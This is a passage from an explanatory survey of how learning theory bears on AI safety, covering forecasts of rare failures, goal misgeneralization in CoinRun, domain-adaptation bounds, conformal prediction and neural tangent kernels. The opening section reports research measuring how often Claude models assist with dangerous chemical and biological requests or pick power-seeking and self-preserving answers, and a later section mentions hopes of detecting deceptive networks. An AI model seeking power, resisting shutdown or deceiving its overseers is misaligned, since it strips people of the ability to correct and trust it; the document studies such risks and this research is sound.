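They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was below 0.02.

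Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the gap was narrower, at 0.14 compared with 0.18.

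These results meet the third level of help because the method beat a simple baseline on a safety task. They do not show that generalization bounds helped, since the method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, and the researchers were working on safety from the start. The forecasts also carry no guarantee. The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires six. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and real queries come from the same distribution, which they acknowledge may fail when attackers adapt to the model.

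### The agent that ignored the coin

A more basic problem is that any bound of this kind no longer holds when the distribution changes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few of them. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

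The trained agent reliably reached the coin. A tight bound on its failure rate would have been low and correct, because new levels from the same generator also had the coin at the end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still avoid enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skill while failing only to pursue the intended goal.

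The agent did pick up some coins on its way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), it got the coin in 59.13 percent of the levels where the coin was placed at random. A baseline agent, used to measure how often a player gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent had become better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then investigated what the agent had learned instead. Its network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. A gradient saliency map of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent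 ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, both of which worked perfectly in training.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another replication, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. So the remedy can be a small change to the training levels, but the developer has to suspect that the coin's position matters before she can make it. A tight bound would have given her no reason to suspect this, because both explanations of the agent's success fit the training levels equally well.

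### Bounds for data that change

Some learning theory does address changed data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier $h$ that somebody trains on a source distribution $S$ and uses on a target distribution $T$. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

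The left side is the error on the target, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error on the source. The middle term measures how far apart the source and target inputs are. It is the largest change, from source to target, in how often two classifiers in the class $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in the class achieves.

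Before deployment, a developer can measure only the source error. Estimating the divergence requires a sample of unlabelled inputs from the target. The omitted sampling term also makes the bound useless for large networks again. For a class with a VC dimension of one million and 50,000 inputs from each distribution, the term is about 8,600 percentage points. Calculating $\lambda$ requires labels from the target, and with those she could test the classifier there directly. Ben-David and colleagues argue that $\lambda$ should often be small, as when users mostly agree about which emails are spam, but this is a judgement about the task that unlabelled data cannot confirm.

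The bound can be useless even when every term is known. Suppose that one type of bug on Dietterich's slides always came with large bubbles and the other with small ones, and that new slides reverse the pairing. A classifier that uses bubble size is perfect on the old slides and always wrong on the new ones, while a classifier that uses the bug's shape is right on both. The two never disagree on the old slides and always disagree on the new ones, so the middle term is 1. Since the shape classifier makes no mistakes on either set, $\lambda$ is 0. The bound on the new error is therefore $0+1+0$, or 100 percent, for both classifiers, even though the shape classifier's actual error is 0.

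Better algorithms cannot remove the need for these assumptions. The simplest example in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) places the inputs at evenly spaced points on a line. Odd-numbered points belong to the source and have the label 0, while even-numbered points belong to the target and have the label 1. Each point's label is fixed, so the relation between input and answer stays the same, as one of the ideas in Amodei and colleagues' review requires. As the points get closer together, the two sets of inputs become almost indistinguishable to a classifier that splits the line at a threshold. Yet a classifier trained on the source learns to answer 0 everywhere and gets nearly the whole target wrong.

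The theorems show that without labels from the target, no algorithm can guarantee success by assuming only that inputs relate to answers in the same way in both distributions and that the inputs are similar. A guarantee is still impossible if the assumption of similar inputs is replaced by the assumption that some classifier would do well on both distributions. Reweighting the training examples to resemble the target does not reliably help either. The paper constructs pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other.

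### Learners that can decline to answer

KWIK learning, described in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so an adversary may choose all of them. For each input, the learner either gives an answer or replies "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct answer, possibly with noise. With high probability, every answer it gives must be within a set accuracy, and the number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a fixed limit. This suits reinforcement learning, where the learner's own actions affect which inputs it sees next.

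The simplest method keeps a list of hypotheses, removes those that observations contradict, and answers only when all the remaining ones agree. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts a fight unless another, the peacemaker, is also present. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Each time the learner says "I don't know", it sees whether a fight happens and rules out at least one pair, so it needs at most 89 such replies to predict fights for all 1,024 possible groups.

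A KWIK learner could have handled the moved coin. If its list of hypotheses included "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end", the two would agree throughout training and disagree the first time the coin was somewhere else, so the learner would ask. This is close to the guarantee of no significant mistakes that Taylor and colleagues wanted, and they cited KWIK as a precedent for it.

They rejected existing versions because the guarantee requires a short list of hypotheses that includes a correct one. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the method's limit on "I don't know" replies is about $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$. The number of replies can be impractical even for much simpler classes. To learn which of $n$ yes-or-no conditions must all hold, a learner that may guess can succeed with at most $n+1$ mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need a number of "I don't know" replies that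 grows like $2^{n/2}$. A short list may also lack the correct hypothesis. If it contains only "go right" and "go to the end wall", and not "get the coin", both hypotheses lead to running past the coin, so the learner never asks. Taylor and colleagues noted that a variant for lists without a correct hypothesis can require exponentially many labels even for linear models.

Conformal prediction needs no list of hypotheses and works with any model. The developer chooses a score that is high when the model gives an answer a low probability. She calculates the score of the true answer for, say, 999 labelled examples and takes the 950th smallest as a threshold. For each new input, she reports the set of all answers that score no higher than the threshold. If the old examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the set has at least a 95 percent chance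 of containing the true answer. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets are large.

Taylor and colleagues accepted that such a predictor detects ambiguity, because it must usually give several answers in ambiguous cases. But they wanted an error rate below 5 percent. They also called the closely related i.i.d. assumption "far too strong" for general use, because the world almost certainly contains regularities that the training data lack.

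The 95 percent is also an average. A predictor could cover the truth for 90 percent of people and for only half of the remaining 10 percent, and still reach 95 percent overall. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact guarantee for each individual is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a developer can get a guarantee for large groups, but she has to name them in advance.

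### From coverage to risk, and from models to policies

Conformal methods have since moved closer to what a safety engineer would ask for. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replaced the chance of missing the right answer with the average of any bounded loss that falls as the system gets more cautious. Let $\lambda$ now stand for the level of caution, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ for the average loss on $n$ calibration examples and $B$ for the largest possible loss. The method picks the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

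$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

and guarantees an average loss of at most $\alpha$ on exchangeable new data.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a network that marks polyps in images of the gut, setting the target for missed polyp pixels at 10 percent and calibrating on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the network missed an average of 9.87 percent on the remaining 781 images. On everyday photographs with several objects each, the method kept the share of missed objects at 9.96 percent. These guarantees are far tighter than those from training-data bounds, and they apply to the model as it is. But random splits of one collection automatically satisfy the exchangeability assumption, and a network can meet a 10 percent average while missing some polyps entirely.

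Bounding rare failures still takes many calibration examples. If the largest possible loss is 1 and the target is one in a million, the formula requires at least 999,999 examples, even if the loss on every one is zero. With fewer, the method uses its most cautious setting, which for the polyp network could mean marking every pixel.

The original guarantee can also fail by any amount if extra caution sometimes increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for such cases and applies them to tumour images and to predictions of reoffending across overlapping race and sex groups. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) extends the approach to systems that act. It uses data from a safe policy to set a parameter that controls which actions the deployed policy takes.

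The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also includes learning theory in the research agenda of The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million that concentrates on areas AISI thinks the safety community underrates. On its *Learning Theory* page, AISI asks for work on how training shapes generalization, because a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) similarly argues that alignment requires an understanding of how data shape a model's internal structure and its generalization. Both are calls for research that would be closer to explaining the coin agent's behavior than to putting a tighter limit on its average error.

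*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) tries to supply new theory by extending the "probably approximately correct" framework from a single task to a family of proxies for what people want. Each proxy has its own loss, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable performance. The theory concerns how many proxies a learner must see to do well on the others. According to the paper, its guarantees depend on how well the family represents the intended objective, and on assumptions that connect the seen proxies with the unseen ones. For the coin agent, somebody would have to include levels with a moved coin in the family before the guarantees could cover them.

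## What does the theory of infinitely wide networks predict, and where do real networks depart from it?

The developer of the coin agent could not calculate before training whether it would learn to seek the coin or the end of the level. The theory of infinitely wide networks allows some calculations of this kind for networks that learn from labelled examples, but its equations are exact only in the limit of infinite width. Networks of ordinary width deviate from these equations, mostly by learning better than the equations predict.

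### Deriving the kernel

A network starts training with random parameters $\theta_0$. While the parameters stay close to these values, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Researchers call the right-hand side the linearized network. It can be a complicated function of the input $x$, but it is linear in the parameters, so training it is like fitting a linear regression. The features in this regression are the entries of the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which do not change during training.

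To see how the output changes over time, take the loss to be half the average squared error over $n$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$. If the training steps are very small, the parameters move almost continuously:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$$

By the chain rule, the output for any input $x$ then changes at the rate

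$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of two inputs' gradients. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other.

This equation holds for any network, but the gradients depend on the parameters, so the kernel normally changes during training and the equation is hard to solve. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that as the layers grow wider, the kernel of a randomly initialized network converges to a function that depends only on the network's depth, its type of unit and how its initial weights are scaled. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays the same throughout training, which removes the difficulty.

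The small model $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j b_j x$ shows why. Here $m$ is the width, hidden unit $j$ computes $b_j x$, and the weights $a_j$ and $b_j$ start as random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For the input $x=1$, the kernel is $K=\frac{1}{m}\sum_j (a_j^2+b_j^2)$. This is an average over the hidden units, so in a wide network it is close to 2 for almost any random draw of the weights.

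If we train this model on the single input $x=1$, the quantity $K^2-4f^2/m$ stays constant. Suppose the output $f$ starts at 0, the kernel $K$ starts at 2 and the target is 10. The kernel ends at 20.1 for a network with one hidden unit, at 2.8 for a network with 100 and at 2.01 for a network with 10,000. Jacot and colleagues observed the same pattern in networks with four layers. With 500 units per layer, the kernel grew visibly over 200 training steps, but with 10,000 it stayed almost fixed.

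### Which functions training learns first

With a fixed kernel, the training equation has an exact solution. Let $r(t)$ be the list of errors $f(x_i)-y_i$ on the training examples at time $t$, and let $\mathbf{K}$ be the table of kernel values for every pair of examples. Then

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{K}\,r, \qquad r(t) = e^{-\mathbf{K}t/n}\,r(0)$$

We can split the errors into eigenmodes, which are patterns of error across the training examples that keep their shape as they shrink. The mode with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $\mathbf{K}/n$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-\lambda_k t}$. The table shows two modes, with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01.

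| Time | Error left in the mode with eigenvalue 1 | Error left in the mode with eigenvalue 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 percent | 99 percent |
| 5 | 0.7 percent | 95 percent |
| 100 | practically none | 37 percent |
| 500 | practically none | 0.7 percent |

At time 5, the network has almost finished learning the first pattern and has hardly begun the second, which takes a hundred times as long. The theory therefore predicts that a network learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first. Jacot and colleagues note that the patterns with small eigenvalues are typically noisier, and that for one standard kernel they vary rapidly. Stopping training early keeps the main patterns and avoids fitting the noise.

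They also estimated the three largest eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits at 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first mode is almost the same for every digit, so a very wide network would correct its average output about 42 times as fast as it learned the first pattern that distinguishes one digit from another.

Such a prediction might have helped Dietterich's laboratory. Suppose each slide has a bubble size $b$ and a bug shape $s$, each coded as 1 or −1, and the kernel for two slides is $K = b\,b' + 0.01\,s\,s'$. Both properties match the label on every training slide. If the output starts at zero, every training step adds a multiple of $b+0.01s$, so the finished classifier is $(b+0.01s)/1.01$. Bubble size gets 99 percent of the weight, so it determines the classifier's answer on a new slide where the two properties conflict.

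Nobody would have known this from the training error, because it is zero for any mixture of the two properties. But the numbers are invented, and a real kernel compares pixels, so somebody would first have to suspect the bubbles and then work out how strongly the kernel responds to them.

### Why there is no feature learning in this limit

The kernel stays fixed because the hidden units hardly change. In the small model above, with 10,000 hidden units, the hidden weights have a typical size of 1, and each needs to change by only about 0.005 to raise the output by 1. These changes are enough because they all push the output in the same direction. Jacot and colleagues proved that in deep networks, too, the change in each hidden unit's activation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. They called this "somewhat counterintuitive" because people usually assume that hidden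 layers learn good representations of the data. They also stressed that many small changes in the lower layers still add up to affect the output.

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a forum post, explains why networks in the NTK limit can't learn features. (GP stands for Gaussian process, a random function that describes an infinitely wide network before training.) A network learns features when its internal units change during training to represent useful things such as curves, elements of grammar or cats. In the NTK limit, a unit that detects cars would have to exist in the random network before training, which is extremely unlikely for anything so complicated. Researchers who inspected its individual units would find almost the same random functions before and after training.

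The fixed kernel also leaves almost no room for transfer, in which a network trained on one task learns a second from less data. Let $f_1$ be the function learned on the first task, and let $X$ and $y$ be the inputs and labels of the second. Training on the second task to completion gives

$$f_2(x) = f_1(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(y-f_1(X)\big)$$

The kernel is the same one the network had before it learned anything, so the first task affects only the starting function $f_1$.

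A commenter objected that this starting function can still help when the new examples leave much of the answer open, and that useful features may be combinations of units rather than single units. The post's author replied that most combinations don't change either, but conceded that the NTK does "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible." If eyes matter in both tasks, for instance, the first task helps with the second only if eyes are related to the answer in the same way in both. If the second task reverses the labels, the starting function makes it harder to learn.

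### Kernels against trained networks

How much this theory matters depends on how closely real networks resemble the infinite-width limit. In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) compared two classic image classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet, with their linearized versions. They also tested wider copies, with up to 60 times as many units per layer for LeNet and 4 times as many for AlexNet. The ImageNet subset they used consisted of ten kinds of snake. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

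| Images and network | Width | Linearized | Ordinary training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | Ordinary | 93.2 | 99.2 | 6.0 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 60 times wider | 98.9 | 99.4 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | Ordinary | 42.3 | 62.5 | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 60 times wider | 65.6 | 78.8 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet snakes, AlexNet | Ordinary | 35.2 | 53.8 | 18.6 |
| ImageNet snakes, AlexNet | 4 times wider | 39.2 | 57.0 | 17.8 |

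The gaps quoted in the forum discussion, 0.5, 13 and 18 points, are for the widened networks. On MNIST at ordinary width, the gap was 12 times as large, and the linearized LeNet did about as well as logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. AlexNet's gap narrowed from 18.6 to 17.8 points, but this means little because the test set had only 500 images and each result came from a single run.

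These gaps reflect more than feature learning. The ordinary linearized LeNet got only 42.9 percent of its CIFAR-10 training images right, although the theory assumes that training fits them all. It has about 60,000 parameters, too few to match ten outputs for each of 50,000 images. A kernel computed directly for infinite width avoids this problem. In an earlier result listed by Samarin and colleagues, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues obtained 77.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with such a kernel and 83.3 percent with the corresponding 21-layer network, a much smaller gap of 6.2 points.

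A difference in accuracy at one training set size can shrink or reverse at another. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how fast the test error falls as the training set grows. They fitted a power law, $\text{error}\approx\alpha\, n^{-\beta}$, where a larger exponent $\beta$ means faster improvement. The task was distinguishing dogs from horses in realistic synthetic pictures. They gave the network and both kernels the same optimizer and scaled the weights so that all three would be identical at infinite width.

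| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Factor by which a thousandfold increase in data divides the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 8.3 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 4.4 |
| Empirical NTK, from the untrained network | 0.185 | 3.6 |

The network's advantage in this experiment therefore grows with the amount of data. Changing the step size, batch size or width did not remove it. Networks a quarter as wide as the original and networks 16 times as wide both had exponents of about 0.28.

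Vyas and colleagues also confirmed that the limit exists. When they widened a network while keeping the number of training images fixed, its error first fell and then rose towards the kernel's. The theory describes networks with many more units in a layer than training examples, but most networks in use have far fewer.

Researchers can instead take the kernel from the network after training has adapted it to the task. When they refit this kernel to the images the network was trained on, it is about as accurate as the network. But when Vyas and colleagues took a kernel from a network trained on 64,000 images and fitted it to data sets of different sizes, its exponent was only 0.097. The kernel has to keep changing as the data grow, and a theory with a fixed kernel cannot predict how. The original kernel did match the network closely for about the first 140 batches of images, or half a pass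 through the data.

Vyas and colleagues claim only that realistic cases like this exist. Their main evidence comes from one two-class image task, and they support it with results from classifying digits in photographs of house numbers as odd or even.

### Optimization, uncertainty and forgetting

A theory can be wrong about a network's accuracy and still be useful in practice. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested three recommendations that researchers had drawn from the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

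The first was about faster training. A linearized network has a simple, bowl-shaped loss, so methods that use the curvature of the loss should converge quickly. An earlier theorem guarantees this for one such method if the network's gradients change little during training. Wenger and colleagues found that the networks they tried violated this condition, even a two-layer network with up to ten million hidden units and only 16 training examples. Real image networks missed it by many orders of magnitude. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to these networks, but the method could still be fast on them, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary.

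Uncertainty is closer to what safety researchers wanted. Wenger and colleagues used bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees the reward only for the action it chose. The learner picks the action with the highest value of

$$\text{predicted reward} + \gamma_t \times \text{uncertainty}$$

so a larger $\gamma_t$ makes it explore more. NTK theory supplies a formula for $\gamma_t$ that comes with a proof of near-optimal performance. In practice, the formula gave enormous values, so the learner explored almost all the time and hardly used what it had learned. Across six data sets, it generally did better only than choosing at random, and a network ten times as wide made no visible difference. A small constant did best, though nobody could have known the right constant in advance. The researchers who proposed the formula had also used a constant in their own experiments.

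The NTK was better for estimating uncertainty than for choosing the setting. When Wenger and colleagues kept the uncertainty estimates from the network's empirical NTK but used a standard Bayesian method to fit their scale to the data, the learner came close to the best constant.

The last test measured how much a network forgets earlier tasks as it learns new ones. The theory suggests that wide networks should forget less because their weights barely move. A two-layer network trained on rotated digits did forget less as it got wider. Wider versions of WideResNet, a deeper image network, forgot less only if training on each task stopped early, and then mainly because they had learned less in the first place. With full training, their weights still moved a long way.

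Wenger and colleagues tested only widths that people use or could feasibly use. Much wider networks might follow the theory, but the required width grows quickly with depth. In one result they cite, it grows with the sixth power of depth, so doubling the number of layers multiplies the required width by 64.

### Infinite networks that learn features

The lack of feature learning comes from one way of scaling the network up, not from infinite width itself. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, explain this by multiplying the network's output by a fixed number $\alpha$. To keep training stable, the step size must then be proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, and in a network of width $m$ each hidden unit changes by roughly

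$$\Delta h \sim \frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt m}$$

With $\alpha=1$ and a width of 10,000, the change is about 0.01, and it vanishes as the width grows, which is the NTK limit. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.01 at this width, the change is about 1 at any width. A small $\alpha$ shrinks the output, so the network can reach its targets only by changing its hidden units substantially.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced the general form of this scaling in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) and called it the maximal update parametrization, or μP. They proved that, within a broad family of scaling rules, every stable and nontrivial limit either learns features or reduces to a fixed kernel, but not both. The μP limit outperformed both the NTK and finite networks at learning word representations and at recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. As the forum post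 notes, the limit is so hard to compute that these experiments used networks with very few layers, linear units or both.

Atanasov and colleagues trained image classifiers with 64 or more channels per layer on CIFAR-10. Wider networks had a higher test loss under the NTK scaling but a lower one under μP. In larger tests on images and Wikipedia text, μP networks of different practical widths had nearly the same loss curves, and their outputs on individual test examples and their internal representations also agreed. An infinite-width theory can therefore describe networks of realistic size, provided it describes the μP limit. μP also lets developers tune settings such as the step size on a small network and reuse them on a wide one.

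Under μP, the infinite-width limit no longer has a simple solution. The network's features depend on the data, so nobody can compute a fixed kernel from the architecture and use it to predict the order in which the network will learn. Methods from physics give equations for the limit, and Atanasov and colleagues show a solution that matches what a trained network learned, but that network had no nonlinearities and distinguished only two classes of small images. For the bug classifier, a prediction about bubbles would again require something close to training the network.

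### Does the optimizer explain the gap?

In *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024), Luke Sernau of Google DeepMind disputes that the missing features are the main problem. He argues that an infinitely wide random network already contains every feature that training could have produced, so the last layer only has to give the useful ones more weight. He blames the optimizer instead. Kernel models imitate plain gradient descent, while most successful networks use methods such as Adam, which keeps a running average of recent gradients and adapts the step size.

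He tested this on a six-layer language model by replacing one standard component with several alternatives. The usual kernel version had a higher loss than an ordinary component whose first layer stayed frozen at its random initial values. Neither could learn features, so feature learning cannot explain the difference. A new kernel version that imitates the Adam optimizer closed the gap.

Sernau claims in the abstract that the new models erase the performance gap with finite models, but his experiment shows only that they match the frozen component. He leaves to future work the question of whether they would catch up with a fully trained component at greater width. His theorem covers which functions the last layer can express, but not how many examples the layer needs to find a good one.

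Vyas and colleagues trained the network and the kernels in the same way, so the optimizer cannot explain their results. Even without momentum, the running average that Sernau considers important, their network had an exponent of 0.310, compared with 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel. A better optimizer does not restore transfer either. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends Yang and Hu's classification to adaptive optimizers such as Adam and concludes that pretraining is "still futile" in the counterpart of the kernel limit.

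Some researchers now use the infinite-width kernel without assuming that it describes the finished network. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Infinite-Width NTKs for Characterizing and Improving Model Training*, DeOliveira, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2025) use the theory to derive a signal that they can compute quickly before training any model. They report that it helps them choose an architecture, check machine-assigned labels, correct wrong labels and identify bias. These tasks may need only a rough ranking of models or examples, which a kernel could provide even if the accuracy it predicts is several points too low. Of these uses, identifying bias before training is the closest to what Dietterich's laboratory needed.

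## What has safety research got out of deep learning theory?

In 2022, trainees in an AI safety programme tried to use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to predict which goal a network would learn. They began with the coin agent, whose training levels were consistent with either the coin or the end of the level as the goal. They reasoned that the network's prior, its built-in preference for some functions over others, must therefore determine which goal it learned. If the NTK described that prior, a developer could predict the goal before deployment.

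### Predicting a goal from the kernel

The trainees explain their method in a forum post, *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*. They wanted an exact definition of what counts as simple for a network. Program length was unsuitable because the parity function, which checks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, takes very little code but is hard for networks to learn.

The NTK offers an alternative because training an infinitely wide network gives the same predictions as Bayesian inference with a particular prior. That prior treats the labels $y$ of a set of inputs as a draw from a Gaussian distribution whose covariances are the kernel values $\mathbf{K}$:

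$$\ln P(y) = -\tfrac12\, y^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1} y + \text{const} = -\tfrac12 \sum_k \frac{(v_k\cdot y)^2}{\lambda_k} + \text{const}$$

Here $v_k$ and $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $\mathbf{K}$. Labels are probable if they consist mostly of patterns with large eigenvalues, which are also the patterns a wide network learns first. To predict how a network will generalize, the trainees put the training and test inputs into one kernel table, try different labels for the test inputs and see which are most probable.

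As an invented example, suppose a training level and a test level each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, and the training level's label is 1, for "run right". The quantity $y^\top\mathbf{K}^{-1}y$ is 1.33 if the test label is also 1, and 4 if it is −1, which makes running right about 3.8 times as probable as the alternative. The trainees never ran such a calculation for the coin game. Their tests used single numbers, evenly spaced along an interval, as inputs.

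On those inputs, all the later eigenvectors were sine waves. The trainees asked what they had learned about alignment from their precise notion of simplicity and answered, "Unfortunately, not too much." They could not use sine waves to express a question such as whether a network is deceptive. They still hoped somebody might prove that a network was very unlikely to learn certain search algorithms. They also suggested a more modest test, checking whether the kernel rates a lion in the snow as more similar to a husky in the snow or to a lion in grass.

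One commenter pointed out that the sine waves come from a symmetry. If shifting all the inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, its eigenvectors must be waves. The eigenvectors for photographs or game levels could therefore be quite different, although one of the trainees expected sine waves there too. A more serious problem is that, whatever the eigenvectors are, somebody would have to translate "deceptive" into a list of labels on particular inputs before the kernel could assign it a probability.

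One of the trainees then reported in the comments that a three-layer network trained on five points had learned a curve with two odd bumps. At the first bump, the kernel correctly favoured a raised value, but the probability kept increasing until the value was about 3, a spike that the network's curve did not have. At the second, the kernel favoured a value in the opposite direction from the network's. The trainee was "deeply confused" and suspected a mistake in the theory or the code.

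In the exact theory, the most probable label at a new input equals the trained network's output there if that output starts at zero. The mismatch should therefore come from the network's limited width, incomplete training or a programming error, but nobody in the discussion identified which. Safety researchers used the theory, so the attempt reached the first level of help, but it gave them no prediction they could trust, even for five points.

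### Features in the kernel of a trained network

The empirical NTK, which researchers compute from an actual network after training, has been more useful. For example, in a 2025 post, *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, Jennifer Lin proposed that the kernel's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues might be the features that the network had learned. For $N$ inputs and one output, the kernel is an $N\times N$ table, so each eigenvector assigns one number to every input. A feature detector does the same, such as by giving a high number to inputs that contain a verb and a low number to the rest.

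Lin (2025) tested this in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, using networks that add two numbers modulo 29, so that 20 + 15 gives 6. Researchers already knew that such networks represent each number $a$ by waves such as $\cos(2\pi k a/29)$, then combine the waves for the two inputs into waves for their sum. The network first memorizes its training examples and later goes from 0 to 100 percent accuracy on the other examples, a delayed improvement called grokking.

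The kernel's eigenvalues fell into two blocks of 56, each matching the size of two families of 28 waves. The first block matched the waves for the separate inputs, with an overlap of 27.54 out of 28 for the first input. The second block matched the waves for the sum, with an overlap of 26.53. Random vectors had an overlap of about 1.8. The match with the sum waves was small before training and rose fastest around the start of grokking.

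The first block was present before training, so Lin suggests that somebody could perhaps have predicted the network's use of waves. The waves come from the symmetry the commenter described in 2022. Adding the same number to one input of every example leaves the untrained kernel almost unchanged, so waves are its natural patterns. The sine waves that were no use to the trainees are the correct answer here only because modular addition has the same symmetry. Language has no comparable symmetry from which anyone could predict the features.

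Lin also tested Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model, on 1,024 excerpts from simple children's stories, looking for eigenvectors that tracked the grammar of the next word the model predicted. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a layer's activity varies most. Each method supplied 25 candidates per layer. For each grammatical feature, Lin chose the best candidate on half of the excerpts and scored it on the other half. The score is the chance that a random excerpt with the feature ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

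| Feature of the predicted word | Empirical NTK | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel scored higher than PCA on 13 of the 14 features, with an average lead of about 0.03 across all 14. PCA is a modest baseline, but Lin argues that the excerpts, with roughly 65,000 words and word fragments, were too small to train a sparse autoencoder, the more usual tool. The comparison may also favour the kernel, because the kernel's gradients involve the model's output and the features describe the word the model outputs.

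Lin says that these networks lie outside the conditions under which the NTK theorems hold, and calls the work a "theoretically-motivated empirical conjecture". The results are also only correlations, since no experiment changed a model's behaviour by intervening on an eigenvector. Lin hopes the method could eventually show when a network acquires a feature during training, which would be useful for safety. For now it reaches the second level of help, because it led a researcher with funding from safety organizations to try a new tool. It does not reach the third level, because the task on which it beat PCA, finding nouns, is not a safety task.

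### Tracing outputs to training data

The NTK approximation has also helped researchers find the training examples that influenced a given output. The accurate way to do this is to retrain the model many times on random subsets of the data and see how the output changes, which can take tens of thousands of training runs. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) used this approximation to estimate the result from a handful of trained models.

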